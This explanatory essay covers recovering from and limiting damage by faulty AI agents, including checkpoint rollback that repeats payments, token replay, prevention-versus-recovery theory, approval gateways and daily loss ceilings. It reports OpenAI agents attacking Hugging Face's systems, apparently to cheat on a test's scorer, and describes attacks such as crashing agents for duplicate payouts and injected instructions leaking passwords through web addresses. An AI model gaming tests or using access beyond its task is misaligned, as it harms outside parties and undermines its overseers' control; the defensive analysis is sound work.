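A stop command does not always stop an agent's effects. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a study of how agent software saves and resumes its work, treats this as a separate problem. It cites SoundGate, a system that checks from outside the agent's software whether a stop command suppresses visible effects. An outside control is also safer if an attacker may have altered the software that runs the agent.

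Stopping an agent abruptly can leave work in a harmful state, such as when it has cancelled a customer's old insurance policy but not yet started the new one. The company should finish or reverse that job before doing anything else. For each action in progress, staff need to find out whether it finished, never started or stopped partway. The agent's log may not show this if the agent stopped before receiving a reply, so staff may have to check with the outside service.

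OpenAI benefited from preserving evidence. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had saved from an outside account used by the agents. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already rotated two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also seen the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package service in its investigation. If OpenAI had deleted the files to clean up quickly, connecting the two incidents might have taken longer.

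In the tax example, the company should correct the 300 rates first, then the orders, the invoices and the tax return. If it starts with the invoices, a program may recreate them overnight from the wrong rates. The company can reissue an unpaid invoice, but a customer who has already paid too much needs a refund.

### What would repair the cause?

An agent's error may come from an ambiguous instruction, a missing check or the model itself, and the wrong diagnosis can lead to a useless repair. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), suggests that the agents were trying to cheat on a test and expected Hugging Face to hold the solutions. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked, not in stealing the answers. If METR is right, removing the solutions from Hugging Face would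 not have taken away the agents' main reason for attacking it.

OpenAI could remove the impossible tasks, but its agents might try the same methods on other difficult tasks if training has taught them to. Its plan includes changes to training and security, but METR did not assess those changes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for outside investigators to examine whether a developer's planned measures would reliably address the root causes of such incidents. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

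A company can test a repair by giving the agent the same task again in an isolated copy of its systems. OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks surrounding systems during cybersecurity exercises. In preliminary results, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software that OpenAI uses in its products. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and a low rate on one known problem does not show that the model is safe on others.

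For that reason, the agent should get its access back gradually. It could begin by reading data and proposing changes, then make changes that someone else can reverse, and only later, with a person's approval, take irreversible actions. OpenAI now decides separately whether each type of work can restart, and did not automatically clear even lower-risk cybersecurity tests.

The company also has to decide how much good behaviour an agent must show before it moves to the next stage. If the company requires 500 correct actions in a row, an agent that makes a mistake in 1% of its actions has a 0.7% chance of passing, but one that makes a mistake in 0.1% of its actions has a 61% chance. The later stages therefore still need limits on how much damage one mistake can do.

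### Restarting can repeat a payment

Many agent programs save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state at different moments. If the agent crashes or makes a mistake, the program can return it to an earlier checkpoint and let it try again. This restores the agent but does not undo what it has done elsewhere.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes the payment and then contacts a service that confirms receipts. The service returns a faulty response, which crashes the agent. The program restores the checkpoint from before the payment, so the agent has no record of having paid and pays Bob again.

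Ordinary payment software prevents duplicate payments by attaching a unique reference to each request. If the program crashes and repeats the request, the bank recognises the reference and ignores the duplicate. But a language model rewrites the request after a restart and may generate a new reference, in which case the bank treats it as a second payment. This can happen even when the model is set to make its output as predictable as possible, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text.

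Bob may also control the receipt service and crash the agent on purpose. If he does so n times, he receives:

$500 × (n + 1)

Three crashes would bring him $2,000, and every payment would look legitimate in the bank's records because each has its own reference.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with one agent program, one model and a simulated bank. The agent made a duplicate payment in all ten trials that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten that did not. This is strong evidence that restoring the checkpoint caused the duplicates, but weaker evidence for their conclusion that agents "inevitably" send different requests, because a true duplication rate of 74% would still produce ten duplicates in ten trials about 5% of the time.

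A survey of 12 widely used agent frameworks found reports of problems with repeated or leftover effects in every one. None guarantees that an outside action will happen exactly once. The survey shows that the problem is widespread, but bug reports don't show how often it happens.

A restart can also bring back a used approval. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of Alice's data, and the agent receives a token that it may use once. After the deletion, a dishonest employee restores the agent to its state just after it received the token and tells it to delete Bob's data. If the server checks only that the token is genuine, it will accept the token again. This attack worked in both trials that Zheng and colleagues ran. A server that kept a list of used tokens refused every attempt.

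Restoring the server itself can have a similar effect. Zheng and colleagues cite a report that a single-use token reappeared in Vault, a program for storing secrets, after someone restored a saved copy of the database. After restoring a system that stores credentials, a company should therefore check that every credential it revoked since the backup is still invalid.

The proposed remedy, ACRFence, would record each irreversible action in a log that survives a restart. After a restart, a second language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request had the same purpose as an earlier one, ACRFence would return the earlier result without repeating the action. If the purpose was different, ACRFence would block the request until someone explicitly approved a new course of action.

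Zheng and colleagues have not yet built this system, and the second model could make mistakes. For example, two payments of $500 to Bob might be a duplicate or two months' rent. For payments, it may be simpler to have the software around the model create the reference from the invoice number. A repeated request would then have the same reference, whatever the model wrote. Someone would have to set up a similar rule for every type of action the agent must not repeat.

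### The rarest capability

Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. They found much more research on storing and retrieving information than on governing it or recovering from errors in it, and they call rollback "the rarest capability". Their definition of recovery includes reversing what the agent derived from a bad record and the decisions that record affected, as well as returning a conversation to an earlier point.

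Their collection is selective, as they acknowledge, and doesn't show how many commercial products support rollback. But it is consistent with the problems Zheng and colleagues found in agent frameworks, and a company should not assume that its agent software includes a working recovery procedure.

Where rollback is possible, someone still has to choose how far back to go. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, suggest the latest checkpoint from which the agent can avoid the failure. If l and u are the ends of the stretch of work that probably contains the error, the choice is:

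r = the largest i between l and u for which checkpoint i no longer contains the cause of the failure

Suppose an agent chooses a supplier at step 12 and learns at step 40 that the supplier does not deliver to Norway. Returning to the checkpoint just before step 12 removes the bad choice and keeps the first 11 steps. But if the agent forgets everything it learned afterwards, it may choose the same supplier again. Yu and colleagues therefore keep a separate memory of useful lessons. This memory should record that the supplier does not deliver to Norway, but not that the order is complete, because the rollback has made that false.

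In the paper's tests, this method improved average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives. The paper also proves that the best result with a free choice of checkpoint and memory is at least as good as the best result with a restricted choice, since the free choice includes all the restricted ones. This doesn't show that a language model will choose well.

Their method resets the agent's environment along with the agent, but a company can't reset a bank or a customer's inbox. It also assumes that the lessons are reliable. If an attacker's instructions caused the failure, a summary of the failed attempt may carry them into the next one. It is then safer to discard the summary and have a person write down what the agent needs to know.

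### Is this just insider-threat response?

Companies already know how to deal with employees who misuse valid access and how to withdraw software updates. One could object that recovery from a faulty agent merely combines the two. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* takes a similar view of the Hugging Face intrusion. It recommends the usual measures, such as least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine accounts, and argues that the new element is "the speed and autonomy of the operator".

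A company can investigate an agent much as it would an employee, by suspending its access, securing records it cannot edit and reviewing its work. Software teams also keep earlier versions and release updates gradually. A company with good practices in both areas already has most of the tools it needs.

Unlike suspending an employee, suspending an agent can leave hundreds of copies at work. If the fault is in the model, every agent that uses the model may have it, so the company may have to suspend a version of the model as well as an account. Investigators can't rely on the agent's explanation of its motives, as the "confession" at PocketOS showed. But they can run the same agent many times under different conditions, which they can't do with an employee. This can be expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits in its investigation.

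Software rollback assumes that the old version worked and will behave as it did before. Knight's experience shows that even an ordinary program's old version may not work. An agent is less likely than an ordinary program to behave as it did before, because the same model may write a different request after a restart or find a key that another agent left for it.

Insider-threat plans also tend to assume that the employer is the victim. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents damaged Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face could close its own weaknesses and replace its credentials, but it could not repair the models or stop the tests. OpenAI could do both, but only after learning that its own agents were behind the intrusion Hugging Face had announced. OpenAI's new response plan will specify who can pause an agent, who contacts affected outsiders and who approves a restart. A company whose agents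 can reach the internet should make the same decisions in advance and give outsiders a way to report an agent that seems out of control.

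## Whether recovery can replace prevention

Nagaraj and Lee argue that recovery cannot replace prevention when an agent causes irreversible harm, even if the company has good backups and a tested recovery plan. A bank can absorb a bad loan because money from elsewhere makes up for it later, but a reserve fund can't make a leaked dataset private again. Nagaraj and Lee turn this argument into a theorem that no amount of detection or rollback will keep a company within its limit on losses if irreversible losses are large and likely enough.

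### The theorem

The theorem concerns three kinds of safeguard. Review detects and blocks harmful actions. Reversibility makes it easier to undo an action's effects. Prevention makes some or all irreversible actions impossible, for example by withholding a permission.

The company limits its expected shortfall, which is the average loss in its worst sessions. If τ = 0.99, these are the worst 1%. Let θ be the smallest loss an irreversible event can cause, and let p be the chance of such an event in one session, under the most dangerous conditions the company wants to withstand. Theorem 1.6 states that without prevention:

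expected shortfall ≥ θ × min(1, p / (1 − τ))

If the right-hand side is above the company's limit, the company needs prevention. The proof has three steps:

1. Enough review and reversibility can bring the recoverable losses as close to zero as the company likes.
2. By assumption, neither affects the irreversible losses, so the total can't fall below them.
3. A share p of sessions each lose at least θ. If p is below 1 − τ, these sessions could fill a share p / (1 − τ) of the worst group, so the average loss there is at least θ × p / (1 − τ).

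In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the minimum loss from an irreversible event (θ) is $50,000, and the probability that a session has one (p) is about 0.0059. Out of 10,000 sessions, about 59 have an irreversible event, and the worst 1% is 100 sessions. The average loss in those 100 is therefore at least 59 × $50,000 / 100 = $29,500. Their simulation gives $147,979, because most of these events cost more than the minimum. The company's limit for this average is $2,500. The inputs are illustrative, but a designer with better estimates could do this calculation before building the agent.

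The result also depends on the type of limit. Suppose the company had instead required that no more than 1% of sessions lose over $2,500. Irreversible events happen in fewer than 1% of sessions, so the company could meet this limit however large the losses from those events were. In the simulation, a moderate amount of review and rollback was enough to meet it. Nagaraj and Lee reasonably reject this kind of limit because it hides the worst losses.

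### How much the assumption contributes

The second step of the proof is assumption A3, that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. This assumption already contains most of the conclusion, because if review and rollback cannot reduce irreversible losses, adding more of them won't help. The theorem's main contribution is to calculate how large the remaining loss must be.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this. If review blocks an irreversible action with probability q, the lower bound shrinks to (1 − q) times its original size. In one of their own simulations, review blocks 90% of the harmful actions it examines. If it examined every action, the simulated shortfall of $147,979 would fall to about $14,800, which is still too high. To get it down to $2,500, review would have to block:

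1 − 2,500 / 147,979 ≈ 98.3%

Review would need to do slightly better than that to allow for recoverable losses. This standard is demanding, but a company can test its reviewers against it. The standard doesn't show that review is useless.

The answer also depends on what is labelled prevention. Nagaraj and Lee count it as prevention if an irreversible action has to go through a separate process with its own authorisation. Requiring a person to approve each payment fits that description, but a person blocking a payment could also count as review.

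Prevention and recovery differ in timing. A safeguard prevents an effect if it stops the effect from happening, and it helps with recovery if it repairs or offsets the effect afterwards. By this definition, recovery can't replace prevention for irreversible effects, because it can't repair them. Detection can help with prevention if it comes early enough for the effect to be stopped.

### Delays, dry runs and approvals

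Railway waits 48 hours after an order to delete a volume before it deletes the data. If someone cancels the order in that time, no data is lost, so the delay is a form of prevention. If the volume also goes offline immediately, bringing it back is recovery from the outage. The delay works only if someone notices the order in time and the agent can't waive the delay.

A holding period on payments works the same way. Cancelling a held payment is prevention, while asking the recipient to return a released one is recovery. Suppose a company eventually notices every mistaken payment, after eight hours on average, and is equally likely to notice it in any hour that it has not yet done so. A hold of t hours then catches this share of mistakes:

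1 − e^(−t/8)

A 24-hour hold catches 95%, and a hold of about 33 hours reaches the 98.3% in the example above. These figures are probably optimistic, because some mistakes come to light only when a supplier complains that its money hasn't arrived. The hold also delays every correct payment. The company could hold only large payments, but an attacker might then split a large payment into small ones.

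A dry run shows what a command would do without carrying it out. It prevents harm only if a person or program checks the result and can stop the real command. The result can also go out of date. A dry run might list 12 files in a folder, but a colleague could add three more before the agent deletes the folder. Deleting only the 12 listed files avoids this problem.

Approval before execution is prevention as long as the agent can't act without it. The gateway in *Bounded Agents* requires a single-use approval token for high-impact actions, tied to the exact action, its parameters and the session. In tests, it refused tokens that were expired, already used or submitted with different parameters. But the token doesn't ensure that the approver reviews the request carefully. Here q is the share of harmful requests that the approver rejects.

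### Stopping halfway

Many irreversible harms happen gradually, so detecting them early can prevent much of the damage even when none of it can be reversed. Suppose an agent starts emailing 200,000 customer records to an outsider at five records a second. Sending them all would take about 11 hours. If the company detects and stops the agent after 12 minutes, it can't take back the 3,600 records already sent, but the other 196,400 (98.2%) stay private.

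At $50 a record, the loss is $180,000 instead of $10 million. To keep it below $50,000, the company would have to stop the agent within 200 seconds. It could also limit the agent to one email a second, so that 12 minutes would expose 720 records and cost $36,000. Neither measure helps if the agent attaches the whole customer list to its first email.

### Can insurance replace prevention?

Nagaraj and Lee's argument that no reserve can make up for irreversible harm is more convincing for leaked medical records than for money. The irreversible event in their simulations is a mistaken transfer with a median size of $80,000. If only the company loses money, an insurance payment of the same amount makes up for the loss, even though it doesn't reverse the transfer.

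Insurance may also cost too much. Irreversible events occur in fewer than 1% of sessions in the theorem's example, so the average irreversible loss per session is 1% of $147,979, or about $1,480. An insurer expecting those conditions would have to charge at least that much for each customer-service session. Removing the agent's permission to make transfers would almost certainly be cheaper.

Insurers also rely on their customers not all having losses at once, but agents that share a model can fail together. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, 256 agents needed a reserve of $153 each to cover recoverable financial losses at the 99% level if they were independent, and $782 each if they shared one model. These figures are also illustrative, but an insurer whose customers all rely on the same few models should expect less benefit from spreading the risk.

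### What limits on agents achieve and cost

*Bounded Agents* tests a stricter form of prevention. Before a session starts, someone declares the task and the types of action and resources it may involve. The gateway refuses anything else, and the agent can't change the declaration.

The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging systems. A program inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, to imitate an agent that an attacker fully controls. Destructive attacks succeeded 38.6% of the time without the gateway and 4.0% with it.

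These rates correspond to 39 and 4 successes in 101 attempts. In 21 of the attempts, the attacker tried to remove a user from a messaging system, which failed even without the gateway. In the other 80, the attacker tried to delete files or emails, and the success rate fell from 48.8% to 5.0% with the gateway.

All four remaining successes were file deletions. A rule against reading and then deleting in the same session would have blocked them, but it would also stop an agent from reading and then deleting a file at a user's request.

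The 4.0% does not estimate how often mistakes would get through. If an agent is asked to delete old files and deletes the wrong ones, the action may still fit the declared task. The gateway is more likely to catch a mistake that takes the agent outside the task, such as changing a production system while working in staging.

The gateway also blocked legitimate work. The table shows how often the agent completed the user's task:

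| System | No gateway | Approvals granted | Approvals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 96.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| Messaging | 73.0% | 60.0% | 56.5% |

Across all 949 combinations of task and attack, the success rate fell from about 84% to roughly 76% when a simulated person granted the approvals (a drop of 8.6 percentage points) and to roughly 70% when the gateway refused them (a drop of 13.9 points).

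These losses come from all the gateway's checks together, and the tests measured them with a different model on a larger set of cases, so they don't show how much is lost to achieve the reduction in destructive attacks. The simulated approvals also took no time, unlike real ones. A company considering such a gateway should measure the loss on its own tasks, since it was close to zero for travel with approvals and almost 19 points for banking without them.

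### How many approvals does it take?

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when different rules would have asked a person for approval. Of these runs, 1,209 were harmless, and in the other 949 the agent encountered an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and they could identify the action responsible in 29 of them.

One rule required confirmation before the agent changed anything. Another, the session guard, added a protection against leaks. Once the agent had read any data, the guard also required confirmation before every call that could send data to a destination not on an approved list.

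| Rule | Attack actions caught, out of 29 | Requests in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before severe actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, treating web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |
| Earlier version, treating every web visit as irreversible | 29 | 1,911 |

The session guard caught 11 more attack actions than the simpler rule, with only nine more requests. All 11 depend on how the rule treats web pages. To open a page, the agent has to send the website an address, so an attacker can obtain a password by persuading the agent to include it in an address on the attacker's website. The simpler rule allows the visit because it looks like reading and seems to change nothing, while the guard treats it as a possible leak.

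When Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reading, the guard caught only 18 of the 29 attack actions, the same number as the simpler rule. The earlier version treated every web visit as irreversible and caught all 29, with only seven more requests than the guard. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from recognising that a web visit can leak data, and little from tracking what the agent has read.

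An attack action counts as caught if the rule would have required approval for it, even though the approver might have said yes. The guard would also have interrupted all but 119 of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent completed its task. If one session in 10,000 contains an attack, an approver would see about 15,700 harmless requests for every session with an attack. The approver would probably not read each one carefully.

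### Looking for an undo first

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use the prospect of recovery to decide which actions to prevent. Their system, POLAR, works out how to undo an action before allowing it:

1. Someone writes down in advance which tools can undo each action, and how completely.
2. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR checks the current records and looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it.
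3. It gives each step a score from 0 to 1. A step that only compensates scores w × (1 − loss), where w is the author's confidence in it. An action that is irreversible or has an outside effect scores 0.
4. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step. POLAR refuses the action if this is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

Suppose an agent plans a booking that it could cancel for a fee. If the author's confidence is 0.95 and the loss is 0.1, the score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855, and POLAR allows the booking. If the plan also includes an action with an irreversible outside effect, the whole plan scores 0 and POLAR blocks it.

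Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. POLAR improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two that had scored best without POLAR scored lower with it. On shop tasks, five of the six models scored lower, probably because POLAR often refused returns and exchanges that customers had asked for.

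Looking for an undo sequence may not have caused the gains. In a separate test of one model on airline tasks, a version of POLAR that refused nearly every change gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent may get a better score by doing less. The scores also don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented. POLAR never tries its undo sequence, so it could approve an action because of an undo that doesn't work, like the Git command that restored the files but lost the record of an unfinished merge.

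*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) uses recovery as a second line of defence. A separate program checks each action before it runs, and the system saves a copy of the data before any destructive action. With default settings, the system blocked 277 of 280 simulated attacks. A saved copy would help with any of the other three only if that attack deleted or changed data.

### Setting a ceiling on irreversible actions

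Many agents' work includes irreversible actions, such as sending emails and paying bills. Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy never lets an agent take one on its own, and allows pre-approved budgets only for compensable actions. A company that accepts more risk could give its agents a budget for irreversible actions too. The gateway in *Bounded Agents* has such a budget, and in one test it allowed two transfers and blocked the third.

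To set its own ceilings, a company first decides the most it is willing to lose in a day, L. For each type of irreversible action i, it then limits the damage one action can do, vᵢ, and chooses a daily number of actions, nᵢ, so that:

Σᵢ nᵢ × vᵢ ≤ L

Here is an allocation for a customer-service agent with an L of $10,000:

| Action | Maximum loss per action | Usual number a day | Daily ceiling | Maximum daily loss |
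|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a customer | $100 | 25 | 40 | $4,000 |
| Email a customer | $50 | 60 | 80 | $4,000 |
| Permanently delete an account | $500 | 2 | 4 | $2,000 |
| Delete the production database | $500,000 | 0 | 0 | $0 |

The maximum losses add up to $10,000. This limit holds however often the agent makes mistakes, which is useful because the error rate is hard to estimate. But it holds only if something outside the agent caps both the number of actions and the loss from each. A $50 maximum for an email, for example, is realistic only if the software prevents the agent from including other customers' data, because one email containing the whole customer list could cost far more than $10,000.

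The ceilings need some room for busy days. If customers request refunds independently and average 25 requests a day, they will make more than 40 on about one day in 500. A ceiling of 30 would be too low on about one day in seven, and would reduce the company's maximum daily loss by only $1,000.

When the agent reaches a ceiling, a person can approve further actions. The agent usually takes 87 irreversible actions a day, so approving all of them would be tedious. With these ceilings, the approver would normally see only a few requests a month and could check each one properly.

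As with the budgets for sub-agents, all agents and sessions should share one count, or three agents could together lose $30,000 a day. *Bounded Agents* keeps separate records for each session, and an attack in its tests got through by reading data in one session and sending it in another. A low limit per session can also allow a lot of harm in total. Nagaraj and Lee point out that allowing one irreversible catastrophe per 1,000 sessions would permit 1,000 a year at a company that runs a million sessions annually.

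The count should cover the previous 24 hours instead of resetting at midnight. Otherwise, an agent could use one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after, and lose $20,000 within minutes.

A daily ceiling doesn't limit how long a fault can last. If the agent caused the maximum loss every day for 30 days before anyone noticed, the company would lose $300,000. Someone should therefore check a sample of the refunds, emails and deletions that stay within the ceilings.
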